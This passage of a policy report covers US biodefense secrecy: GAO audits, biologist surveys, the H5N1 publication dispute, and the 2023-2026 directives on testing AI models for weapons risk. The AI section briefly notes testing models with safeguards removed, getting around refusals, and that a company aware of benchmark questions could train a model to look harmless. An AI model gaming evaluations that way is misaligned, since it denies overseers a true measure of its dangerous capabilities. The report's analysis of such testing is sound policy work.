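GAO relied on the agencies' own explanations for why they withheld data. An official who distrusts Homeland Security may find it easier to cite privacy law than to admit that distrust, so the audits probably understate territorial behavior. GAO also did not survey state or local health departments for the 2015 audit, although these departments collect much of the information.

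The published audits are fairly good evidence about the sharing of health data, but they reveal very little about how often a classified report fails to reach a doctor who could have used it. GAO issues some audits in both a restricted version and a public version that omits sensitive passages, and the public can't judge how much those passages would change the conclusions.

### An invented case: six patients in two states

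Suppose a foreign group infects six people with a rare bacterium that causes pneumonia. Three go to a hospital in one state, and the other three go to a hospital in a neighboring state.

Each hospital's laboratory reports to its own state, so neither state knows of more than three cases. If the states' systems can't exchange data, both may attribute the cases to chance, even before any secrecy rule applies.

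Both states can report to the CDC, but the data agreements may keep the CDC from passing the patients' records to the biosurveillance center, which would then have only what the CDC posts publicly. That public data has become less dependable. *Federal Health Data Takes Biggest Hit as Trump Administration Purges Nearly 400* (Global Biodefense, August 2026) described a tracker of deleted and altered government datasets, in which 40 percent of the affected records concerned public health surveillance. The center's analysts also read the CDC's exchange for unusual outbreaks, so a state official could reach them by posting a note there, but only if that official thought the cases odd enough to mention.

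Suppose also that sheep died of the same infection near one of the towns a week earlier. Agriculture officials might hesitate to share the news because other countries could stop buying American meat.

Clearances first matter when the center shares its suspicions with Homeland Security's intelligence office. The two have written classified reports together. A state epidemiologist may supply the facts for such a report but lack the clearance to read it.

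Meanwhile, the CIA has an informant's report that the group was looking for this bacterium. The report is in a compartment, and the officers with access have no reason to think about six pneumonia patients. The emergency disclosure rule would let the agency head tell the CDC's doctors, but someone must first connect the report to the patients.

That job may fall to the White House. In 2015, the center ran a procedure for calling the agencies' analysts together over a possible biological event, and the National Security Council staff ran another for senior officials. Five of the 19 agencies GAO interviewed were unclear about the difference. Either procedure would need someone at the White House who understood the biology and could read the CIA's report.

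### The loss of staff in 2025 and 2026

By the end of Biden's term, as many as 30 people at the White House worked on biological security. *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, a Washington Post report from August 2026 reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes how the team shrank after President Trump returned to office. According to three former officials, at times nobody there worked only on biosecurity. The White House relied on a changing handful of people, including a part-timer from the research organization RAND, two CIA employees with little expertise in the field, and a junior fellow without a security clearance. Without a clearance, the fellow could have read about the six patients in the invented case but not about the group that infected them.

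The White House also removed all the staff of its pandemic office. Think Global Health reported that the National Security Council's biosecurity directorate had no staff left after its head, Gerald Parker, resigned in July 2025. He had earlier run Homeland Security's threat analysis program. The administration revived the pandemic office when Ebola spread in Africa in the spring of 2026.

The Post also reported that reorganizations had broken up the parts of ODNI and Homeland Security responsible for biological threats. Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, which oversaw the biosurveillance center in 2023, had just over 250 federal employees and about twice as many contractors before it closed, according to Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Poised to Nix WMD Office at DHS*. In May, Coyle (2026) wrote in *DHS CWMD Office to Close* that the office no longer existed and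 that a civil service coordinator had replaced its assistant secretary. Coyle thought some of the moves were sensible, such as sending the office's trainers to the Federal Emergency Management Agency, but expected the work to lose influence. The office lasted little more than a year after its plans satisfied GAO in February 2025, though they were supposed to run until 2029.

A White House official told the Post that the administration's commitment to "addressing AI and biological safety risks is clear and ongoing", and that it was strengthening an inadequate Biden-era policy. The official did not address the questions about staffing. The former officials spoke anonymously, and some may have been defending their own work, but the White House official did not dispute their numbers.

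The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* offered a partial defense, noting that presidents have always organized this work in different ways and that moving pandemic planning into the National Security Council had reunited it with the rest of biodefense. In principle, that move removes the kind of boundary auditors criticize. But the article also concluded that the cuts had left too few people, and merging offices does little for information sharing without enough staff.

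CGSR (2026), a research center at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, saw the latest decline as part of a boom-and-bust cycle in White House interest that goes back nearly 30 years. By the autumn, there were some signs of a recovery. Wilkinson reported that Homeland Security's science directorate wanted to create new positions to lead its biosurveillance work. *Protecting Americans from Biological Threats* (Friedrichs, Morrison and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a biodefense working group, called for reversing the decline of the whole enterprise. Paul Friedrichs had led the White House pandemic office under Biden, so he was partly arguing for what he had helped to build. Recommendations posted by The Republic of Agora (2026) include a new ODNI unit for intelligence on biological threats, although Congress had already assigned that job once.

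### The case against wide sharing

Security officials have their own examples of agencies sharing too freely, including two leaks by people who had clearances but did not need most of what they took. After September 11, the State Department made many of its cables available on a classified network used by the military. In 2010, Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied more than 250,000 cables and gave them to WikiLeaks. One cable listed foreign sites whose loss could seriously harm the United States, including a Danish company that made smallpox vaccine. Jack Teixeira, who maintained computer systems for the Massachusetts Air National Guard, later posted secret documents in an online chat group.

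The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the Army's biodefense institute, sent the 2001 anthrax letters. He died before he could be tried, and a National Academies review found that the scientific evidence alone was inconclusive. If the FBI was right, need-to-know rules would not have stopped him, because his job required access to anthrax. But the case makes it harder to assume that everyone who works in biodefense can safely receive a list of its weaknesses.

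The risk added by sharing a file depends heavily on how many more people can read it. Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leaking the file in a given year, independently of the others. With 50 readers, the yearly chance of a leak is about 0.05 percent. Adding 20 CDC doctors raises it to 0.07 percent, while putting the file on a network open to 500,000 people raises it to more than 99 percent. The leaks are therefore a strong argument against letting everyone search everything, but a weak one against telling a few doctors which bacterium to look for.

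The aggregation argument also applies to a combined database of the kind Congress wanted, because anyone who could see what all the monitoring systems detect could work out what they miss. The center therefore writes different versions of its products. In 2023 it sent its daily list to about 1,500 federal addresses, sometimes with sensitive material. It sent a version without that material to about 650 state, local and tribal addresses, including those of people who would treat the first patients.

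## Surveys and testimony on how academic biologists see biodefense secrecy

Most American biologists work outside the agencies that hold biodefense data, and few ever read a classified document. Researchers have surveyed them about police visits, pathogen rules and the misuse of research, but only occasionally about classification itself. Their answers are therefore better evidence of how they view security controls in general than of how they view secrecy, and low response rates weaken the evidence on both.

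### From the open laboratory to the classified one

University biologists build their careers on published papers, which hiring committees read, other laboratories cite, and funders use to judge new proposals. In *Biosecurity and Secrecy Policy*, the law scholar Brian Gorman describes publication as integral to scientists' professional lives and quotes Harold Varmus, a Nobel laureate in medicine, as saying half-jokingly, "All we want is fame." Someone who spends five years on a secret project may have nothing to show the next employer, which is partly why Ira Baldwin pressed the Army to let Detrick's scientists publish.

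Classified work also has far fewer possible reviewers. An open journal can send a paper to anyone in the world, including the author's harshest critic, but the manager of a secret project can use only reviewers who have a clearance and a need-to-know. Suppose that 200 people understand a technique well enough to judge it, that 80 of them are American citizens, and that one in ten of the Americans holds the right clearance. That leaves eight reviewers, some of whom will be the author's colleagues or depend on the same agency for money.

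The government normally grants security clearances only to citizens, but American laboratories rely heavily on foreign students and junior researchers, so a professor who took on a classified project might have to leave half the group out of it. Nationality can also limit unclassified work. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0*, the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 bars several kinds of "restricted persons," including visitors from designated countries, from working with the most dangerous pathogens.

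The hardest adjustment may be to official claims about threats, which biologists cannot check by repeating an experiment.

Gorman thinks biologists idealize their openness, because companies keep results secret for profit and some universities already run classified laboratories alongside open ones. Gorman also argues that controls on sensitive information are a logical extension of the physical controls on pathogens, which few scientists opposed. But physical controls don't stop anyone from reading about the pathogens, so a biologist can consistently accept them and still object to secrecy.

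### The 2007 survey on misuse of research

In 2007 the National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science surveyed life scientists about "dual use" research, which has a peaceful purpose but could help someone do harm. They published the results in *A Survey of Attitudes and Actions on Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* (2009).

The National Research Council's chapter on method, *Approach*, describes the survey's weaknesses. The organizers invited 10,000 of the roughly 24,000 AAAS life scientists whose e-mail addresses they had. Between August and October 2007, 1,570 people completed the questionnaire and another 384 answered part of it, a response rate of 16 percent, or 20 percent counting partial answers. To protect anonymity, AAAS separated names from answers, so nobody could check how those who replied differed from those who did not. The committee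 that interpreted the results refused to generalize from them, even to other AAAS members.

Of the 1,744 people who answered the question, 260, or 15 percent, said they had changed their work because they feared that someone might use it for bioterrorism. The National Academies' *Results of the Survey* records that most of the committee had not expected so many. In an informal poll of 59 specialists at a biosecurity meeting in Budapest in 2008, 43 guessed that fewer than ten American life scientists had made such changes. The survey's results rule out that guess despite the low response rate. Even if everyone who ignored the invitation had changed nothing, the 260 would still be almost 3 percent of those with working addresses.

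The most common precaution was to limit conversations about research, which about 9 percent of respondents had done. Another 4 percent had avoided working with particular colleagues or students, and 4 percent had dropped an experiment. Only 1 percent had decided against submitting a paper, so journal editors saw very little of this caution. The American Society for Microbiology had screened more than 16,000 manuscripts for dangerous content. Authors had modified four, and the society had rejected two more because their authors would not fully describe their methods.

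Private caution of this kind is less accountable than classification. An official who classifies a finding must be able to describe the damage its release would do, and someone can later appeal the decision, but a scientist who stops talking to a foreign colleague leaves no record and doesn't have to justify the choice to anyone. The committee worried that some respondents were overreacting by ending collaborations and keeping foreigners out of their laboratories. One respondent wrote that the largest threat was giving foreign students and researchers any access to academic laboratories.

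The survey also asked about seven possible security measures, including classifying findings that could be misused, and none won majority support. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), classification averaged 2.6 among academics, 2.7 among government scientists and 2.9 among industry scientists. Scientists who considered their own research dual use supported it less than others did, at 2.3 against 2.6.

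Academic and government scientists differed little in their support for classification, which counts against the idea that government work makes biologists favor secrecy. However, only about 125 respondents worked for government, and the published breakdown does not separate people with clearances from the rest. About 21 percent of government scientists had changed their research, compared with 12 percent of academics. The government scientists' greater caution may reflect employers' rules that affected their habits more than their opinions, or they may have done more dangerous research.

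### Distrust on both sides

In 2008 the FBI and the Federation of American Scientists surveyed AAAS members to find out why scientists were wary of federal agents. Of the 10,969 members who were sent the questionnaire, 1,332 (about 12 percent) completed it. *FAS Releases Survey Results on the Attitudes of Scientists Toward Law Enforcement* reports that 76 percent of respondents thought law enforcement officers did not understand their work, and 71 percent thought the agencies cared more about restricting research than about its scientific value. Some 63 percent saw officers as overzealous about security and interested in censorship, and 55 percent expected them to restrict publication.

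Only 15 percent of respondents had ever dealt with law enforcement professionally, so most were judging by reputation. The federation gave a margin of error of 2.7 percentage points, which covers only random sampling error and assumes that everyone was equally likely to respond. If scientists who disliked the FBI were more likely to reply, the true figures could be much lower. Despite their distrust, the same respondents were willing to help investigators in certain situations.

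AAAS's *Competing Responsibilities?* (2010) records a January 2010 meeting that AAAS and two associations of universities held for scientists, university leaders, security officials and policymakers to discuss the problem. The organizers did not seek consensus, and the report has no sample or response rate, so it is more useful for explaining the distrust than for measuring it.

Security officials often argued from general images of terrorism, such as the attack on the World Trade Center. People at universities worried more about animal-rights attacks, computer crime and campus shootings, which they had experienced. Scientists who handled a microbe every day also tended to find it less alarming than intelligence officers did, and they did not think more paperwork made the work safer. The report mentions rules requiring security clearances to use equipment that posed minimal risk, which may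 have reduced regulators' credibility.

Participants wanted officials to show that new controls were based on evidence of a real threat. The request is reasonable, but officials often cannot meet it without endangering a source.

Some people in security doubted the scientists in return. Robin Cleveland, a member of a federal commission on weapons of mass destruction, told a Senate committee in December 2008 that scientists did not act responsibly and that the government should require them to take courses on the risks of their research.

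A milder version of that complaint has some support. In *Researchers carefully protect dangerous pathogens* (2015), the biosecurity specialist Carole Baskin described a study co-written with an information-security expert and a laboratory safety officer. They compared the official guidelines for protecting data on dangerous pathogens with the standards for federal computer systems, and found that the guidelines did not meet even the lowest standard. For example, the guidelines mentioned firewalls but did not explain how to configure or manage one securely.

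Baskin also considered scientists largely uneducated about information security. They shared computers, connected microscopes and freezers to networks, and had not been trained to be wary of friendly questions about their work. The three did not survey anyone, so this is informed opinion. If it is right, a biologist may object to secrecy on principle and also be poor at keeping the few secrets that matter.

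### What pathogen rules did to research

Complaints about secrecy in biology are often mixed with complaints about regulation. Since 2001, Congress has restricted who may hold "select agents", which are microbes and toxins listed as dangerous. Laboratories must register and pass inspections, and their staff must pass background checks. About 11,000 people had approval in January 2015. They can publish most of their results.

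Schatz reported in *When the FBI Asks, Should Scientists Tell?* that Ron Atlas, the incoming president of the American Society for Microbiology, feared closer police scrutiny of anyone who studied dangerous pathogens. Tom Foral, a graduate student at the University of Connecticut, faced prison and large fines for keeping anthrax samples he should have destroyed. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* reported that the resulting record could end his hopes of a military career.

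A 2010 analysis led by Elizabeth Casman compared research on the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus before and after the laws of 2001 and 2002. The most striking result, which Casman gave in The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, was that scientists published an average of 17 anthrax papers per $1 million of funding before 2002 and only three afterward.

More encouragingly, the yearly number of papers rose, more researchers entered the field, and more institutions worked together. American and foreign scientists wrote more Ebola papers together, but they collaborated less on anthrax research that did not involve live, dangerous bacteria, even though the new rules affected that research least. Some scientists may have been avoiding foreign partners when no law required it, much as respondents to the 2007 survey described. Authors also left the field faster than before, which did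 not happen in research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, the unlisted germ that Casman's team used for comparison.

These figures concern regulated open research, so they are not evidence that classification makes science less productive. They also don't isolate the effect of regulation, because biodefense funding grew enormously after the anthrax letters. A field that suddenly receives far more money will probably produce fewer papers per dollar while newcomers learn the work and laboratories expand.

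Surveys of the affected scientists also had mixed results. The National Academies cite a 2006 study by Fischer in which all 28 scientists who responded had abandoned at least one project because of the rules. In the much larger 2007 survey, only 24 percent of those who had worked with listed agents reported changing their research, but the question concerned fear of misuse, not the burden of regulation. In 2008, Victoria Sutton, a law professor at Texas Tech University, surveyed 509 senior researchers at federally funded biodefense centers. Of the 201 who replied, more than 93 percent agreed that the government should regulate these agents.

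According to *Pathogen Security*, the microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman raised the more basic objection that the rules might hinder research on treatments and vaccines and so leave society more vulnerable. Secrecy could do the same kind of damage, but it would be harder to measure because papers missing from the literature might have been written and kept secret.

### A more recent survey

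In *Unmet Expectations*, Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025) surveyed biologists at one prestigious American university in January and February 2022 about how much they think about misuse. They contacted 347 people and received 183 responses (53 percent), then discarded 56 that were too hasty or failed attention checks. The remaining 127 participants answered different sets of questions, so many results are based on about 35 people.

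Large majorities felt some personal responsibility for the risks of their work, including 93 percent of those who answered the question about releasing harmful information. But only 7 percent had received training focused on that subject, compared with 70 percent for laboratory accidents. Among students, postdoctoral researchers and staff, the most common answer was that they had never or almost never considered the risk in their own laboratory. Most participants worked at low or moderate safety levels and none at the highest, so classified biodefense was remote from their daily work. Many biologists may have no settled view of secrecy because they have never had to form one.

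Greene and colleagues also asked how burdensome dealing with harmful information would be at different stages of a project. On a five-point scale, the average rating rose from 2.4 during design to 2.6 during data collection and 3.3 during writing and publication. This supports one part of Reagan's 1985 directive, which directs agencies to decide about classification before they award a grant. A biologist who learns at the start that a project will be secret can decline it instead of finding out after working on it for years.

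### The bird flu papers

In late 2011 biologists and security officials disagreed over two finished papers. Laboratories led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had studied how H5N1 bird flu might become able to spread between mammals. The US government had paid for the research, and none of it was classified. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, recommended in December that the journals remove key details.

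The board met again on March 29 and 30, 2012. NSABB (2012) said it would consider revised manuscripts, unpublished information about the disease's spread, and security information from a classified briefing. The board then reversed its position, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions, according to CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012).

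One member, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, wrote to the government that officials had arranged the meeting to produce that result. He called the secret briefing "one of the most incomplete and, dare I say, useless" he had ever heard. According to CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision*, he said it had left out the dangers that careless or rogue scientists might repeat the experiments without proper precautions and that eco-terrorists might release a more contagious virus among pigs. CIDRAP News belongs to the University of Minnesota center that Osterholm directs, but other outlets quoted the same letter. The National Institutes of Health denied slanting the agenda, as CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* reported.

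Osterholm also believed the briefing had influenced many members. Outsiders cannot tell how much, because other things had changed since December. The authors had clarified their papers and added data, and officials had effectively withdrawn the option of giving the full details only to vetted experts, which they considered too difficult to arrange. According to Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*, that left members to choose between full publication and none. A member who had favored restricted sharing might therefore have voted to publish even if the briefing had been worthless.

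The board could tell the public that it had heard secret information, how it had voted and what it thought of the papers, but not what the briefers had said. Osterholm partly got around this by describing what the briefing had left out. His criticism gave readers some idea of the briefing's quality, but nobody without a clearance could check whether it was fair.

### The anthrax letters review

The H5N1 board knew before its meeting that it would hear classified information, but the National Research Council panel examining the science in the anthrax letters investigation learned only late in its review that relevant classified work existed. The panel publicly concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the anthrax had come from. It could explain its reasoning about the open evidence, but it could not tell readers whether a full examination of the classified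 work would have strengthened or weakened the FBI's case against Bruce Ivins. A panel that learns of such work late can do little more than qualify its findings, whereas earlier notice would let it ask for access or recruit members with the right clearances.

### How biologists interpret secrecy

Some biologists suspect that secrecy hides weak evidence. The demand at the 2010 meeting for proof that threats were real suggests this. Osterholm's letter is stronger support because he had heard the secret material and, after 20 years of biosecurity work for the health department, could compare it with other briefings. But he did not think the danger was exaggerated. He named two points the briefing had left out, and both would have made publication look riskier, so an insider's contempt for a secret briefing does not always support the case for openness.

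Others have suspected that secrecy hides offensive work. It did before 1969, and biologists such as Theodor Rosebury and Salvador Luria objected to the work itself. Arms-control specialists and lawyers, including Jonathan Tucker and David Fidler, were among the critics who raised the suspicion again over the projects disclosed in 2001. The 2007 and 2022 surveys show little about how many biologists share this suspicion, because their questions concerned misuse of scientists' own research, not the government's intentions.

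A third group regards some secrecy as reasonable caution. One respondent to the 2007 survey wanted people doing dual use research to undergo security clearance, because an attacker might well come from a laboratory that studied the agent. The H5N1 board's members took a similar position in their first decision, when they asked journals to withhold details that no official had classified. Their plan to give vetted experts the full papers resembled Gorman's proposal for a select academy of researchers with access to high-risk data.

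An individual biologist may support secrecy in some cases and oppose it in others. Atlas, who had worried in 2001 about police scrutiny, compared government regulation of sensitive scientific information to "a license to think" in 2005. He then chaired the committee that interpreted the 2007 survey, and the committee thought that scientists who kept quiet about risky results might be acting responsibly. Atlas mainly objected to the government making the decision. The survey's respondents seem to have agreed, since almost 90 percent wanted the scientist in charge of a project to make the first assessment of its risks, and only 26 percent wanted more federal oversight.

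## Official texts that send AI weapons-risk testing through national security channels

AI companies make the first assessment of their own models' risks, as most biologists in the 2007 survey wanted scientists to do for their own projects. Since 2023, presidents have also wanted government testers to find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and they have sent part of that work to agencies that operate in secret. Their directives are much better evidence of what presidents wanted than of what happened, since agencies can miss a deadline, neglect an order, or finish the work without announcing it.

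President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI safety, on October 30, 2023. Section 4.8 called for a separate memorandum on AI and national security, which Biden issued a year later. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He did not rescind the memorandum until June 2026.

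### Who tests what under Memorandum 25

Section 3.3 of the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as Memorandum 25, divided testing of "frontier" models among several agencies. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and private companies build nearly all of them.

Section 3.3(c) made the US testing center the companies' main contact in the government. The center, then called the AI Safety Institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and has changed its name twice since. It was to lead voluntary, unclassified testing of models before their release, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and models' ability to act on their own, but not nuclear risk. Other agencies would add classified tests in their own fields, and these tests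 were also voluntary for the companies.

Section 3.3(e) required the center to test at least two unreleased models within 180 days, partly for their ability to speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons. The center also had to issue guidance for developers on measuring such abilities within the same period.

Unclassified testing has practical advantages. Company engineers seldom have clearances, but they can discuss an unclassified result with the testers and fix the model. In biology, testers can also check many of a model's answers against published papers. The center had to share its findings with the president's national security adviser, other agencies and the model's developer, but section 3.3(e) did not require it to publish the results for any particular model, even if they were unclassified.

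Section 3.3(f) gave nuclear and radiological testing to the Department of Energy, acting mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Much of the reason is that, by law, nuclear weapons information is classified from the moment it is created. A tester needs access to that information to judge whether a model's answer about bomb design is right, but can't simply tell the company that it is, since that would confirm a secret.

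The nuclear clause was the most detailed in the section. The White House wanted facilities for classified and unclassified tests, automated evaluations, manual testing in which people question a model and try to make it misbehave, and a secure way to move companies' models into the facilities. The Department of Energy had 180 days to complete its first evaluations, each within 30 days of receiving a model. It was to test models largely as they were and, where appropriate, after extra training that might make them more capable. A similar clause gave the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days to develop classified tests of whether models could speed up hacking.

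Any agency that tested a model for safety had to share the results with the testing center within 30 days, as far as the rules on classified information allowed. The center would be the main channel for warning the developer about a dangerous ability. A company might therefore learn that its model needed a fix without learning why, like the uncleared colleague in the detector case who is told to run a second test.

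### The biological roadmap

The government was further behind on classified biological testing. The White House wanted working tests for cyber and nuclear risks within months, but section 3.3(g) of the memorandum first required a plan for chemical and biological risks. Energy, Homeland Security and the testing center had 210 days to write a roadmap for classified evaluations, in consultation with the Pentagon, and Energy had 270 days to set up a pilot project with suitable facilities. *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024), a Department of Energy statement issued the day after the memorandum, likewise said that the department would lead on nuclear risk but only "coordinate across the U.S. government" on chemical and biological assessments.

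The White House did not explain in the public text why biology needed classified tests as well as unclassified ones, but Homeland Security's part in the plan suggests a reason. The department was to supply information about threats, help interpret the results and advise other agencies on reducing the risks. If a model gives competent help with a laboratory step that textbooks also explain, a tester might reasonably consider it a minor concern. An analyst who has read a secret report that a particular group keeps failing at that step would rate it much higher. Because the biology is already public, classifying the test would mainly protect the source of that report.

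The roadmap also had to address how to keep tests from being "misconstrued as offensive capability development". The concern is understandable after the dispute over Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson. Someone testing whether a model can help an attacker has to ask it for the kind of help an attacker would want. To find out whether the advice works, a laboratory might have to try part of it, and would have to do so in secret.

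The White House left the choice of safeguards to the people writing the roadmap. They could have used Jonathan Tucker's ideas for secret biodefense projects, such as declaring the tests under the treaty while withholding the results.

The roadmap was due on May 22, 2025, and the pilot on July 21. Every testing deadline in section 3.3, starting with the NSA's on February 21, fell after Trump took office. It is unclear whether the agencies produced the roadmap or the pilot. The White House had told them to send the roadmap to the national security adviser but did not require them to publish it, so they could have completed it without outsiders knowing, or dropped it without having to explain themselves to anyone but the White House. The closure of Homeland Security's office for countering weapons of mass destruction probably made the department's advisory role harder.

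Memorandum 25 also dealt with open research. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024) describes a clause under which the National Science Foundation would bring together universities and scientific publishers to write voluntary standards for publishing biological models and data. These standards would be closer to the self-restraint many biologists prefer than to classification.

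In another clause, the White House warned that AI systems had already extracted hidden information from redacted and anonymized data, and told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to consider what this meant for declassification. The warning strengthens the aggregation argument. If a model can infer redacted text from the surrounding sentences, a cautious official has a reason to redact those sentences too. The memorandum also listed "classification and compartmentalization" among the difficulties that defense and intelligence agencies should address in their policies on using AI.

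### The agreements of May 2026

The testing center continued its work under Trump, with new instructions. In July 2025 the administration published its AI strategy, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. The House Science Committee held a hearing on the plan's policy recommendations in January 2026 to help it decide what to put into law (*Advancing America's AI Action Plan*, 2026). By then or soon afterward, the center had renegotiated its agreements with AI companies to reflect the plan.

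On May 5, 2026, the center announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the government evaluate their models before and after release. The new agreements "support testing in classified environments". The center said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Developers often gave it versions with reduced or removed safeguards.

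A commercial model normally refuses to help with weapons, so testing the ordinary version mostly measures how well the refusals work. Testers have good reason to want a version without safeguards, because it shows what someone could learn by stealing the model or getting around the refusals. But that version is also more dangerous if it leaks, which is a reason to test it in a secure building even when none of the questions are secret.

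Memorandum 25 had given the center the unclassified tests and left most classified ones to other agencies, but the center's own agreements now allowed for both. The center also convenes the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which NIST describes as a group of experts from several agencies. Evaluators from across the government may take part in a test, and they regularly give feedback through the taskforce.

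In principle, the taskforce is a sensible answer to stovepiping, because a biologist at one agency and an intelligence analyst at another can look at the same model. But NIST's announcement did not name the member agencies or explain how experts with different clearances share a result. Some members of a taskforce may still lack the clearance to read the most important file.

The figure of 40 evaluations is also hard to interpret because NIST gave no breakdown by type of risk, so it could include many biological tests or very few. The announcement referred only to "national security-related capabilities and risks" and didn't mention biology, although *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to US government AI testing programme* (Desmarais, 2026) reported that the tests would cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. An agreement that permits classified testing also doesn't prove that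 any has taken place.

In May the Pentagon also made separate agreements with eight AI companies to put their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Those agreements cover the use of AI in military work and don't require anyone to find out whether a model could help a terrorist grow a pathogen.

The safeguard against misunderstanding would be particularly useful for the kind of test the May agreements allow, in which government staff in a classified room could question an unrestricted model about weapons. NIST announced no equivalent safeguard. The agencies may have one internally, but foreign governments have no way of knowing that.

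### Order 14409 and the turn to cyber

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. Section 3(a) requires a classified process for benchmarking models' advanced cyber capabilities. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order does not mention biological or chemical weapons.

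The official reasons were also about computers. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the aims as stronger cybersecurity, protection of critical infrastructure and continued American leadership in AI. Publishing such a benchmark might reveal which attacks the NSA knows about, and a company that had seen the questions could train its model to look harmless. But keeping it secret means outside researchers can't check whether the threshold makes sense.

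Section 3(b) sets up a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. Earlier drafts had allowed up to 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license or approval for new models, so the order does not require government review before release.

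Participation may feel less voluntary to companies than the text suggests. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Companies that want government business have another reason to cooperate. The Congressional Research Service also points out that a company that declined would leave a gap in the testing, and 30 days might be too short to find every serious problem. It also warns that if companies send the government sensitive details of their models, the federal computers storing them could become a target for theft.

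The order also moved the testing center to a supporting role. Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency lead the process, and NIST is one of several bodies they consult. This makes sense for hacking, where the NSA has the expertise, but it would work badly for biology because most people who understand pathogens work elsewhere.

On August 3 a White House official said the administration had finalized the voluntary cyber tests, but did not immediately explain what the government would measure or how it would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Two days later, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House and AI firms were working on secret safety measures and that lawmakers had criticized an "ad-hoc" strategy. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*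 (2026), its October proposals for strengthening the order, the Federation of American Scientists objected to accepting AI's most consequential outputs on "institutional faith" instead of verifiable evidence. Biologists had demanded much the same kind of evidence from security officials in 2010.

### NSPM-11 replaces Memorandum 25

Three days after the order, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Section 3(f) "rescinds and replaces" Memorandum 25 and its associated guidance. The public text has no clause on testing models for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons risks, so the presidential instructions behind the unclassified biosecurity tests, the nuclear tests and the biological roadmap ended that day.

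The new memorandum's testing clauses are mainly about whether the government can depend on the AI it uses, so a model could pass every test and still give good advice to someone building a biological weapon. Section 5(f) gave defense and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for evaluating AI systems, "at appropriate classification levels". Section 4(b) calls for an AI test range for national security uses, if Congress provides the money.

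The list of recipients also changed. Biden addressed Memorandum 25 to the secretaries of commerce and of health and human services, among others. Trump's list omits both, although the testing center is in the Commerce Department. It still includes Energy and Homeland Security.

The White House said it replaced the memorandum because earlier administrations had slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the result as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. This explains the emphasis on buying and using AI, but it doesn't show that officials had decided biological testing was unnecessary.

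Officials may have moved biological testing into the classified annex on "sensitive national security issues" that Section 3(d) promises within 90 days, by September 3, 2026. The annex might assign the testing to an agency that can do it well, or might not mention it. Memorandum 25 also had a classified annex, so the public could read only part of the policy in 2024 too. Officials may also have thought that the May agreements made a new instruction unnecessary.

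Rescinding an instruction does not forbid the work. NSPM-11 leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, so the Department of Energy can presumably keep testing models for nuclear risk if companies cooperate. But the public list of duties and dates is gone, which Congress or an auditor could have used to ask why something was late.

| Risk | Lead under Memorandum 25 | Classification | Public directives since June 2026 |
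|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical, tests before release | US testing center | Unclassified | No clause; the center's agreements with companies allow classified tests as well |
| Biological and chemical, secret tests | Energy, Homeland Security and the testing center to plan them; Energy to run a pilot | Classified | No clause |
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy | Both | No clause |
| Cyber | US testing center for open tests, NSA for secret ones | Both | Order 14409 requires classified benchmarking, with the NSA setting the threshold |

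### The September accord and later policies on biology

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). Unlike Order 14409 and the public text of NSPM-11, the accord mentions biological risk. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which quotes much of the document, each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment in areas like "cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats".

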